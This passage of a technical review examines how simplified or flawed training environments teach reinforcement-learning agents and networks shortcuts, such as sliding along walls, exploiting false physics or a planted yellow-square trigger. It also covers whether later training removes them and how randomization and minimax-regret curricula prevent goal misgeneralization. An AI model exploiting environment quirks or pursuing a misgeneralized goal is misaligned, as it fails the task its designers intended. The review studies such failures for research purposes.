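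Surprisingly, making objects nearly weightless and nearly frictionless reduced the robot's performance by only 7 points. One likely reason is that the models learned by copying demonstrations rather than by searching for whatever earned a reward, so they had little opportunity to find a trick that worked only in low gravity. Performance fell most in the hammer and bottle tasks, where the robot needs a secure grip.

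Trial and error doesn't always lead to such tricks either. In a separate experiment without the distorted physics, adding reinforcement learning in the simulator raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4%.

These results are compatible with those from Spot. Spot's built-in controller moved the legs, while the arm policies had to handle contact themselves. All the arm policies learned from the same number of demonstrations, so simulation that needed less compute gave them no extra practice. In the arm study, the poor physics came from false values for gravity and friction, whereas Truong and colleagues left the legs out altogether.

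### Three ways to simplify object picking

In *Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Breyer, Furrer and colleagues tried several ways of making one task easier and tested the resulting policies on a real arm. The robot had to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it, guided by a depth camera on its wrist.

Two of the policies followed a curriculum that began with objects close together and just below the hand. The robot had to lift an object by 1 cm at first and by 10 cm at the end. The task became harder each time the policy succeeded in 70% of recent attempts. One policy earned a reward only for completing the lift, while the other also earned rewards for partial progress.

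A third policy started with a simpler task in which the hand moved down automatically and closed at a set height, so the policy controlled only the hand's horizontal position and rotation. Breyer and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate this policy with full control of the hand, and continued training the network on the full task.

| Training | One object, simulated | One object, real | Pile of objects, simulated | Pile of objects, real |
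|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, reward for progress | 94% | 85% | 98% | 78% |
| Curriculum, reward only at the end | 96% | 75% | 91% | 58% |
| Automatic descent first | 90% | 90% | 98% | 70% |

Each real figure comes from 40 attempts, so a difference of 5 points is only two attempts.

All three policies trained with the same faulty physics. The simulator had high friction and only rough object shapes, so a weak grip on the edge of an object often held in simulation but failed on the real robot. Breyer and colleagues also attribute failures to collisions that triggered the robot's safety stop, and to fingers that closed too early because of noise in the real depth images.

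The policy first trained with automatic descent kept a strong tendency to move the hand down, even after further training on the full task. The two curriculum policies had learned to raise the hand after a failed grasp or when no object was visible, which gave them a better view. In a simulated task of clearing five objects from a table, the policy with the downward habit succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 94% and 86% for the two curriculum policies.

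The same early stage may also have helped the policy learn to avoid collisions, because it ended an attempt without reward if the hand hit something on the way down. Breyer and colleagues think this is why the policy had less trouble with collisions on the real robot than the curriculum policy that was rewarded only at the end.

### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

The sliding agents and the weak grips suggest that leaving a mechanism out is safer than modeling it falsely in a way that benefits the agent. Spot's missing legs fit this too. But leaving a mechanism out can also create a false advantage, as it did for a robot boat.

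Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained policies to steer a small catamaran to floating waste. The boat's electronics limit how quickly the thrust can change. One policy trained in a simulator with this limit, and the other trained in a simulator where thrust could change instantly. On the water, the first policy passed within 15 cm of all 15 targets. The second reached only 73% of them on its first approach, used about twice as much energy and swung from side to side.

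The policy trained with the limit coped well with much more obvious problems. It still reached every target when the boat carried an extra 5.2 kg off center, and 93% of targets when one thruster responded to only half of each command. Omitting the limit did more harm because the policy trained without it learned to steer in a way that relied on an ability the boat lacked.

The other cases need the same check for false abilities:

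| Simplification | Left out or false? | False advantage during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model of slipping feet | False | Unrealistic grip on the ground | Two thirds of the distance lost on the robot |
| Sliding along walls | False | Cutting corners | Large loss in simulated homes, no clear loss in the laboratory |
| Spot without legs | Left out | None that mattered | Success in every real trial |
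| Spot with simulated legs | Partly false | None, but speed seemed too risky | Failure in a third or more of real trials |
| Humanoid without walking | Left out | Moving without any risk of a fall | Fewer successes in simulation |
| Arm with distorted gravity and friction | False | Little, since the models copied demonstrations | Success down from 38% to 31% |
| Arm with crude pictures | Left out | None | Success down from 38% to 15% |
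| Picking with high friction | False | Weak grips that held | Some grips failed on the robot |
| Boat without the thrust limit | Left out | Instant changes of thrust | Success down from 100% to 73% |

The simple version of the rule fails for the boat and the humanoid, where leaving something out of the simulator removed a limit. A better test is whether the policy can do something in the simulator that it can't do on the robot, and whether training would reward it for doing so. Leaving out Spot's legs was harmless because the real Spot could carry out the commands the policy learned to give.

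Even this version covers only shortcuts. The arm policies trained on crude images had no trick to exploit, but they also could not learn what real scenes look like. If Truong and colleagues are right about the simulated legs, a false danger can also teach a policy the bad habit of avoiding speeds that are safe in reality.

Cutler and colleagues found optimistic simulators safer than pessimistic ones, but their agents could still practice in the real environment and correct their mistakes. A policy deployed on a robot without further learning cannot do this, so false optimism in the simulator becomes a serious risk.

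A few robot tests during the search can reduce that risk. Mouret and colleagues used about ten to predict which gaits the simulator would represent accurately, then searched for gaits that scored well on both speed and predicted accuracy. The gaits they found covered nearly the same distance in the simulator and on the robot, where they beat the gaits from every other method tested. This accuracy meant giving up some speed, since faster gaits existed both in the simulator and on the robot.

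## Whether later training removes the shortcut

In a curriculum, unlike in most of the robot tests, training continues on the target task. This later training can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut lowers reward on that task, the learner encounters the lower reward often enough to learn from it, and the network's weights can still change.

A shortcut that barely hurts performance will usually survive later training. This is probably why the habit of moving the hand down persisted in Breyer and colleagues' object-picking study, where the policy still succeeded in most attempts.

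### Mistakes that hide their own cost

A learner is more likely to encounter a shortcut's drawbacks if the shortcut leads it to do something than if it leads it to avoid something. An agent that slides along walls to cut corners gets stuck as soon as a wall stops it, but an agent that has learned never to push the Sokoban box doesn't discover the reward a push would now earn.

Suppose such an agent tries the action it avoids, pushing the box, once in every 1,000 chances, and a push succeeds only when the box is yellow, which is a quarter of the time. In 4,000 chances, it gets on average one reward and three failed pushes that lose 10 points each. An agent that already responds to color can connect the success with yellow. But neither the painted stage nor the grey one gave this agent any reason to use color. If it ignores color, its few pushes lose points on average, which reinforces its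 avoidance of pushing.

Rare attempts also slow the learning itself. In a simple model, the agent takes the action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts, and the action is worth R more than the alternative. The average gain is pR, and the size of each correction to θ depends on the slope of that gain:

p(1 − p)R.

The slope is 0.25R at p = 0.5 and about 0.001R at p = 0.001, so an agent that has learned to avoid a good action starts relearning it about 250 times more slowly than an agent with no preference.

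One remedy is to make the agent explore again at each new stage. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, the agent had to cross a grid of burning forest, and its moves became completely random at the start of each stage, then gradually less so. Curricula of three to six stages all ended with 100% success on the hardest map. A curriculum of only the two hardest maps ended with 0%, and so did every agent that trained on a single map, even with as many steps as the longest curriculum. Random moves help only if they sometimes lead to the reward, and on the hardest map they apparently almost never did. Every curriculum included the return to random moves, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

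Renewed exploration is a problem when failures are dangerous. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that became too cautious because early penalties discouraged exploration. Resetting their networks to overcome this caution caused significantly more failures during training.

### From sliding walls to solid ones

The most direct test of whether the shortcut persists uses the wall sliding that Kadian and colleagues had studied in Habitat. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained agents with sliding and then continued training them without it. Each agent received a photograph taken in a scanned building and had 1,000 steps to stop within 1 m of where it was taken.

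One agent used a small visual network that learned only from the navigation reward. The other, DEBiT, used a much larger visual network that had already learned to estimate where one photograph was taken relative to another. Monaci and colleagues kept that network fixed while training the rest of the agent. The results below come from tests without sliding in 14 unseen buildings. The SPL score combines success with the directness of the route.

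| Training | Small agent: success | Small agent: SPL | DEBiT: success | DEBiT: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sliding | 31.7% | 0.187 | 81.7% | 0.520 |
| With sliding | 54.6% | 0.275 | 59.5% | 0.354 |
| With sliding, then without | 65.7% | 0.341 | 79.6% | 0.469 |

The small agent did better after training with false physics, which allowed sliding, than after training with correct physics, even before any correction. But it had still learned a shortcut. It succeeded 83.6% of the time when the test also allowed sliding, and its success rate was 29 percentage points lower when the test did not. In most of its failures without sliding, it got stuck and ran out of time far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide along obstacles.

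The small agent trained without sliding failed differently, usually by stopping too early and in the wrong place. Monaci and colleagues think it spent so much of its training stuck that it rarely saw the goal up close and never learned to recognize it. To test this, they kept some parts of the agent trained with sliding and trained the rest from scratch without sliding.

| Parts kept from the small agent trained with sliding | Success with the kept parts frozen | Success with the kept parts trained further |
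|---|---|---|
| All | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Visual network only | 26.4% | 38.5% |
| Memory and decision network only | 0.0% | 6.1% |

The visual network alone raised success from 31.7% to 38.5%, so part of the agent's gain from sliding was improved visual perception. In a separate test that supports this, Monaci and colleagues froze each visual network and trained a small add-on to estimate the goal's position and direction from its output. The estimate was within 2 m and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the network had learned with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had learned without. After the switch to solid walls, the figure was 41.4%, so the agent kept nearly all of this ability.

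The last row of the table is harder to interpret. A memory and decision network can use only the kind of signal that its original visual network produced, so a new visual network would have to learn to produce the same kind. The low scores may reflect that difficulty, so they don't show that the decisions were bad.

DEBiT shows the shortcut more clearly because it could already compare photographs and had less to gain from an easier environment. Training with sliding lowered its success rate by 22.2 points, and further training without sliding recovered 20.1 of them. SPL recovered proportionally less, regaining 0.115 of the 0.166 it had lost. SPL divided by the success rate, a rough measure of how direct the successful routes were, was 0.64 for the agent trained without sliding and 0.59 for the agent first trained with it, both before and after its further training. The extra training seems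 to have taught the agent to avoid getting stuck but not to take more direct routes. Part of the difference in directness could also come from harder routes that the agent completed only after the extra training.

The agents in the first two rows of the first table trained for 500 million steps, and those in the last row trained for 600 million. The small agent's advantage of 54.6% over 31.7% compares agents with equal training, but the extra steps may have helped it reach 65.7%. Even with the extra steps, DEBiT finished 2.1 points behind direct training. That gap is too small to show that the shortcut survived, because changing the shape of DEBiT's memory network moved the direct-training score by about as much, from 81.7% to 83.7%.

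Sliding changes what happens after an action, so this stage replaced the environment rather than only lowering its fidelity, and it did teach a shortcut. Further training, a fifth as much as the agent had already had, removed most of the damage, and for the small agent the stage was worth including anyway. Solid walls are a favorable case for removing a shortcut, though, because relying on sliding hurts an agent's performance in almost any furnished room.

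### A rule added at the end

Ghasemipour, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with a different unrealistic ability in *Blocks Assemble! Learning to Assemble with Large-Scale Structured Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in simulation to join up to 16 magnetic blocks into given shapes, using two virtual grippers. The grippers moved blocks directly, without robot arms or fingers, so they could release one block and instantly grab another at a distance. The agent came to rely on rapid switches that no physical gripper could make.

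After training an agent for more than 2.5 billion steps, Ghasemipour and colleagues added a rule that disabled a gripper for two steps whenever it switched blocks. Each attempt lasted at most 100 steps, so frequent switching now used up much of the time. The agent's success rate fell sharply, then recovered in less than 100 million steps, under 4% of the original training.

An agent that trained under the rule from the beginning still made little progress on many of the shapes after 1.5 billion steps. Without the rule, 1 billion steps had been enough for 87.3% success on the largest training shapes, so the shorter training time doesn't explain the failure. The rule made the task much harder to learn from scratch, but an agent that had already learned the task without the rule could adjust to it fairly easily.

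As with solid walls, the agent incurred the penalty many times in every attempt. The recovery in success doesn't show how much the agent changed its behavior, since it could have planned around the delay while still switching more often than a real robot should. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test the result on physical arms, which would also have to reach and grasp each block.

### Biases planted in image networks

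Researchers can test persistence more closely in image recognition, because they can plant a shortcut in the first stage and look for it after the second. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in a large collection and trained a network on that collection. They then fine-tuned the network on other collections without the squares, such as birds, cars and food. Finally, they added the square to test pictures the network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong.

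Networks exposed to the square in the first stage were more easily misled by it than networks that were not. The effect was strongest when fine-tuning changed only the last layer. It was weaker when every layer could change, and in that case most of the other network types tested were more resistant than the study's main one. The number of squares in the first stage made no consistent difference to how much of the bias survived.

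Salman and colleagues explain the survival with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature x of a picture by a weight w and adds the results. If y is the correct answer, 0 or 1, and σ turns the sum into a probability, one training step changes the weights in proportion to

(y − σ(w · x)) x.

Suppose the first feature measures the shape of an object and the second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The first stage leaves the weights at (1, 3). If no picture in the second stage contains a yellow square, the second feature is always 0, so every change to its weight is also 0. The weight stays at 3 and the shortcut remains, however long this stage continues.

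The obvious remedy is to include squares in the second stage that are unrelated to the class. When Salman and colleagues spread squares evenly across all the classes, training the whole network removed the bias, but training only the last layer left some of it.

A more natural bias was harder to remove. A network first learned to tell old faces from young ones using pictures in which 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. Fine-tuning then used equal numbers of old and young men and women, so gender no longer predicted age. The network still tended to call men old and women young, even when fine-tuning changed every layer.

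Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained one network to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces, then fine-tuned all four to detect other features. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in the rate of false alarms, such as reporting eye bags on a face that has none. After fine-tuning on 1,024 pictures, the gender network was no more biased than the most biased of the other three for seven of the 11 features. It was more biased for the other four, including earrings and eye bags.

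The inherited bias disappeared with enough fine-tuning data. About 512 pictures were enough for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see and more strongly linked with gender in that collection. Bias was most likely to persist when gender was easier to detect than the feature and helped predict it in the fine-tuning pictures.

Changing the mix of fine-tuning pictures also worked. In the next experiment, Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning pictures but kept it at 20% in the test. The network had learned from unlabeled pictures before fine-tuning. Its accuracy score is the chance that it rates a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

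| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | Accuracy score | Gap in false alarms between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Giving some pictures more weight, without collecting new ones, reduced the gap from 45 to 17 points. The fine-tuning pictures caused some of the original gap, because at 20% they taught the link between men and eye bags again. The table therefore measures how well a final stage can control bias from both stages.

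Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more lasting bias because they froze most of the network. This fits the results for the yellow square but not those for age, where the bias remained after every layer was trained on balanced faces. The content of the first stage may matter too. The network in the age experiment had already learned to use gender in answering the final question. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned about gender but nothing about eye bags, so it had no existing answer to correct. A curriculum usually resembles the age experiment, because its early stages train the network on a version of the target task.

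### When the network resists change

Even a serious and frequent mistake may survive if the network has become hard to change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *primacy bias* for cases in which a network trained first on one task does worse on a second than a network that starts from scratch. In a well-known case, the *warm start*, a network trained on part of an image collection and then on all of it ends up less accurate on new images than one trained on the whole collection from the start. *Loss of plasticity* is a broader term for a declining ability to learn new things.

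*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several faults that can contribute to loss of plasticity: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and layers whose outputs become too similar. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause is still unknown and that researchers usually judge plasticity by performance. A low score after a change of stage therefore doesn't show whether the network has kept a shortcut, lacks a skill or can't learn.

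Some reinforcement-learning methods add a cause of their own, because they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Suppose the agent stores every step and replays one stored step, chosen at random, after each new one. By step N, it will have replayed step i about

ln(N/i)

times. After a million steps, this comes to 6.9 times for step 1,000 and only 0.7 times for step 500,000. Early experience has ten times as much influence, just because it has been in the store for longer.

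Resetting the network doesn't solve this if the store of old experience stays the same. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that an agent still fitted its early experience too closely after several resets. In a curriculum, that experience would come from the earlier stage. If that stage was a stand-in with false rewards, the agent would keep learning from those rewards after the environment had changed. Suau and colleagues found that a large store of old experience protected agents from bad habits, but in their maze the old experience was correct.

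In image networks, much of the resistance to later training comes from the learning rate, which usually falls during training. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated an experiment by Achille and colleagues in which early blur did lasting damage. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs of degraded pictures it was 0.0014, which made each correction from the sharp pictures about 70 times smaller than it would have been at the start. When Pawlak returned the rate to 0.1 at the switch to sharp pictures, most of the damage disappeared. The same change completely removed the performance loss from a warm start.

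In one version of the warm start, the network began training on only 2% of the pictures, which lowered its final accuracy more than starting with the whole collection in very poor quality. Simple practice environments often have little variety, so stages that replace the environment could be particularly at risk of similar harm, although Pawlak tested only pictures.

Restarting the learning rate was less effective when the early stage had degraded only some kinds of object. The network then confused those objects with others while its overall accuracy stayed high. Many shortcuts probably also affect only certain situations and leave the average score almost unchanged.

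Lyle and colleagues show that the learning rate can also fall without anyone lowering it. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the output, so only their relative sizes matter. Weights tend to grow during training, and a step of a given size then changes their relative sizes less. For ordinary gradient descent, the effective learning rate is

η / ‖θ‖²,

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter.

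To counteract this, Lyle and colleagues held the weights at their original size and raised the learning rate again when the data changed. In one experiment, networks trained first on 10%, 50% or all of an image dataset, then on all of it. With both changes, they reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much data they started with. In reinforcement learning, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped agents in some Atari games but made training unstable in others. Stopping the increases early and continuing at a low rate gave more reliable gains.

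The timing of the first stage may make a shortcut harder to remove. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and found that they lost plasticity fastest early in training, when a curriculum's simplified stages take place. Adding noise sped up the loss in the harder tasks but could slow it in easier ones. Removing noise from an early stage could therefore help or harm plasticity, depending on how hard the task is.

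### Gradual changes and long training

Changing the task gradually can preserve a network's ability to learn. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on a long series of tasks in which it had to memorize random labels for pictures of digits. When the tasks changed suddenly, its training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When each change was divided into 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Gradually replacing examples of the old task with new ones also worked well on language tasks.

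Few curricula have 50 unrelated stages, and the loss was much smaller when networks could reuse what they had learned. Vogelsang and colleagues found that making the change gradual made little difference when there was only one switch, from blurred pictures to sharp ones.

Gradual change may also help a shortcut survive. Liu and Mou explain their result by picturing training as a descent into a valley whose lowest point is the best solution nearby. A sudden change of task can leave the network in a poor valley of a new landscape. If the landscape shifts slowly, the valley moves and the network stays at the bottom of it. Their theorem guarantees that the network will reach the new version of its old solution, but not that it will find a better valley elsewhere. If the old solution was a shortcut, the new version could be one too.

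Large language models seem to stay close to their old solutions even when the later training is long. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. They found that the trained models often behaved much like

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where f(x; θ₀) is the output of the model before this training, and θ − θ₀ is the change in its weights. This is a linear model built on features from the earlier stage, and the features themselves hardly changed. Salman and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers should then apply approximately: a shortcut that the new examples don't touch will stay where it is.

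Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they controlled both stages. They first trained a network to recognize digits from pictures in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits in the second, and the fewer of its weights changed.

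In both the small network and the language models, training on a mixture mainly improved what the learner could already do. Rare success is one likely reason. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q = 0.001, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1.6%, so most rounds of practice on that problem give training nothing to reinforce. The same thing happens when an agent avoids the yellow box, because training can't reinforce an action the agent doesn't take.

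Training only on hard problems moved the models further from their old features and helped them solve problems they previously couldn't. But when this training went on for long, they began to fail at easy problems they had solved before. A final stage long enough to remove an early shortcut may therefore also remove some of the skills the early stages were meant to teach, unless the models keep practicing them.

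## Randomizing, mixing and adversarially choosing the stages

Designers can try to prevent a shortcut from being rewarded, rather than rely on a long final stage to remove it. They do this by changing what the learner practices on before it comes to depend on the stand-in's quirks.

### Varying the simulator at random

The simplest way to do this is *domain randomization*: training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, so that the learner can't rely on the quirks of any single version. Let θ stand for the settings of one version, such as its friction, lighting and layout, and let V(π; θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns there. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

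E_{θ∼P}[V(π; θ)],

which is the average over P, the distribution from which the designer draws the settings.

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut by sliding along walls. The shortcut always works in versions of the environment that allow sliding and never works in the others, while a careful route works 90% of the time in both. If the agent can't tell the versions apart, the shortcut's success rate equals the share of versions that allow sliding, so the careful route is better once more than a tenth of the versions prevent sliding.

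The idea was already in use in the 1990s, before it had its name, when Nick Jakobi evolved robot controllers by scoring many candidates in a simulator and breeding new ones from the best. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) divides a simulator into features that match reality, which a controller may safely use, and details that exist only because the simulator has to fill a gap. For example, a designer may know only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13, but the simulator has to return a specific value. If it always returns 7, a controller may come to depend on that value. If the rule for picking the value changes from trial to trial, a controller can depend only on the range.

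Each controller's score was its average over several trials, so controllers that relied on an arbitrary detail did well in some trials and badly in others, and had lower averages than those that relied on the real features. Controllers from such simulators worked on two real robots. One robot performed a simple memory task, and the other told a triangle from a square and steered toward the triangle.

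Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to camera images. They trained a network to find an object on a table, using only crude simulated pictures. They randomized the lights, the camera position, the clutter on the table, and the color and pattern of every surface. Because the object's own color varied, the network could recognize it only by its shape and size. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, still higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 cm error on simulated pictures.

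Deciding how much each simulator setting should vary can take a lot of human work, as Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*. In 2019, OpenAI automated part of this work for a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training began with a single version of the simulator, and the range of each setting widened as the policy learned to handle the current range, so the randomization became a curriculum.

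But engineers still had to list the settings. Jakobi considered this the hardest part, because the arbitrary details of a simulator are often side effects of its implementation and are easy to miss. Habitat's sliding walls were one such detail, and a designer could have randomized every texture, light and floor plan and still left the sliding in every version. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, which made it possible to estimate positions from a single camera, but their training data gave the network no examples of a higher table.

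Randomizing the wrong feature can also remove information the learner needs. Suppose the designer of the Sokoban stage painted the box yellow or blue at random, independently of the hidden variable that sets the reward. Pushing a box of either color would be worth −5 on average, so the agent would learn never to push, just as it did when every box was yellow.

Random variation may also include some distinguishing situations but too few, as it did in the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

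### How much variation is enough

A designer may not need to vary every part of the environment. In *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments*, Panayiotou and Simsek (2024) tested several ways of varying a small game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The size of the lake, the start, the goal and the holes could all change between attempts.

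Some agents saw the whole lake as a grid. Others had a *factored* representation, which describes a situation by a few meaningful variables, here only the distance from each neighboring square to the goal. Those distances are enough to choose the best move. This removes detail safely because it merges only situations that call for the same action.

Agents that saw the whole grid usually failed when the lake changed, whichever curriculum they had followed. The factored agents did better unless they had practiced on only one lake. Those that had solved about 25% of new lakes, fell into a hole in about 9%, and got stuck moving back and forth in the rest. Giving an agent the right information was therefore not enough to make it learn the right rule, because it could do well on a single lake without learning one.

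Shuffling 15 stored lakes between attempts worked about as well as using a new random lake every time, and the gains leveled off at about 13 lakes. Varying only the position of the holes or only that of the goal was also enough, but varying only the lake's size or only the starting point was not.

To find promising features, Panayiotou and Simsek trained agents on one lake, then changed one feature at a time and measured the *regret*, or how far the agents fell short of the best possible score. Moving the start, the goal or the holes caused high regret, while changing the size did not. High regret was a useful but unreliable guide, since varying the start was not enough to teach a general rule.

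None of the resulting policies was close to perfect:

| What varied in practice | Moves compared with an optimal agent | Falls into a hole per 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.6 times as many | 24.8 |
| Choice among 15 stored lakes | 4.5 times as many | 7.8 |
| Holes only | 6.8 times as many | 5.2 |
| Goal only | 8.8 times as many | 5.4 |

The agents that fell less often also moved less efficiently, so they may have made fewer attempts in 900 steps. They also seem to have kept learning after the switch to random lakes, and the figures come from the period after their performance settled. The table therefore doesn't isolate what they learned during practice.

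### Choosing the levels with the most regret

Regret can also drive the whole curriculum. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the adversary picks the agent's practice levels and updates its choices as the agent learns. In the version based on regret, it looks for levels where

G(π; θ) = max_{π′} V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

is large. The first term is the best score that any policy could earn on level θ, and the second is the agent's own. The agent tries to reduce its regret on whatever mix of levels Λ the adversary chooses, so the goal of training is

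min_π max_Λ E_{θ∼Λ}[G(π; θ)].

This is called *minimax regret*. An adversary that looked only for low scores could choose mazes with no way through, which would teach the agent nothing. The regret in such a maze is 0, because the best possible score is also 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization if training comes close enough to the optimum. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee doesn't depend on how rare the distinguishing levels were initially, unlike their theorem about ordinary training.

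This holds because a policy that can see which level it is in could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix in deployment.

An adversary can give the agent that always goes to the corner of the maze a regret of 1 by always putting the cheese somewhere else. If the agent that looks for the cheese has a 2% chance of getting lost in any maze, the adversary can never raise its regret above 0.02.

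The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose any level that occurs in deployment. For example, an adversary that can't move the cheese won't expose a habit of going to the corner. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid. An imperfect adversary weakens it further, in proportion to how far its choices fall short of the worst case.

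As in the earlier theorem, the reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. An adversary can't fix the painted Sokoban stage, because an agent that never pushes plays that stage perfectly and so has no regret.

### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two adversaries. The first kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and alternated between testing new random levels and training the agent on stored ones. The second, called ACCEL, also made small random changes to the stored levels.

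Each adversary needed an estimate of regret. One version estimated regret as the highest score the agent had reached on a level minus its current average there. The other calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, randomization produced agents with the corner habit, but no version of the adversary did. ACCEL with exact scores did best, preventing the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

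When the original training levels included no distinguishing levels, whether ACCEL prevented the failure depended on what its edits could change. In the main experiments, its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so there were none for it to find. In a separate test, allowing edits that could create such levels prevented the failure.

The less advanced adversaries all failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. In the game of keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than plain randomization. The distinguishing levels had only 3 chests and 10 keys, so an agent rarely earned a high score by chance. Suppose the best possible score on such a level is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1. If it now earns 1 every time, its true regret is 2 but its estimated regret is 0, so the adversary drops the level the agent most needs.

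This problem is hard to avoid because an agent with a strong shortcut may never see the higher score it could get. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) describe two more problems in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. First, training cannot remove some regret. If hidden information or chance limits every policy to a score of 0.7 on a level where the regret calculation assumes that 1 is possible, regret there never falls below 0.3, and the adversary may keep choosing that level even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Second, earlier guarantees applied only if the agent and the adversary settled into a stable balance, and nothing ensured that they would.

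Monette and colleagues designed a method that provably converges under certain conditions. The adversary adjusts each level's probability in small steps and gets a bonus for spreading its choices, so it can't fix on a single level. But the proof guarantees only that training reaches a point where small changes no longer help. A policy that uses a shortcut could meet that condition, so the theorem about goal misgeneralization doesn't follow.

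In practice, they relaxed some of the conditions because that worked better, and the method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments. They note that plain randomization can perform as well as other methods in simple environments but does worse in complex ones. They also note that methods that select levels usually work best when the agent trains on some unselected levels too.

One popular alternative to regret avoids having to know the best possible score. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the *learnability* of the level is

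p(1 − p).

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. Selecting levels by learnability may be a poor way to find shortcuts. An agent that always goes to the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere have a learnability of 0 although their regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied how selection by learnability affects goal misgeneralization.

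### Mixing simulation with reality

Both randomization and regret-based selection can work without any practice in the real setting. When some real data is available, designers can mix it with simulated data throughout training instead of saving it for a final stage. Roboticists call this *co-training*. The usual version teaches a policy to imitate demonstrations and minimizes

L = w L_real + (1 − w) L_sim,

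where L_real and L_sim are the policy's errors on real and simulated demonstrations, and w is the chance that each training example is real.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training on a robot arm and a humanoid, with three tasks each, such as moving a cup or closing a cabinet door. They had 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and thousands of simulated ones. Average success was 45.3% with real data alone and 83.2% with the full mixture. Part of the gain comes from the door task, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the averages are 52.4% and 79.8%.

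The simulated data also helped by including a wider range of objects and positions than the real data. Adding it raised the humanoid's success rate from 10% to 80% when picking up unfamiliar objects, and from 43% to 100% for objects in a part of the table missing from the real demonstrations.

A very small share of real data can be enough. In the cup task, the best mixture was 99% simulated, but when the simulated share rose to 99.5% and 99.9%, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. *HyperSim* (2026), a system for robot arms, also uses only a small share of real data, and presents mixing as a way to make policies learn features that simulation and reality have in common.

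### Telling simulation from reality

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* that good policies learn to tell simulation from reality, as well as learning features common to both. Their robot pushed a T-shaped block into position on a table. With 50 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and the best mixture with simulated data raised this to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, it succeeded every time without any simulated data.

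Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a policy's internal activity whether an image came from simulation or reality. The classifiers were 100% accurate using the part of the network that processes images and 74% to 93% accurate using the last layer before the action, so that layer still contained information about the image's source.
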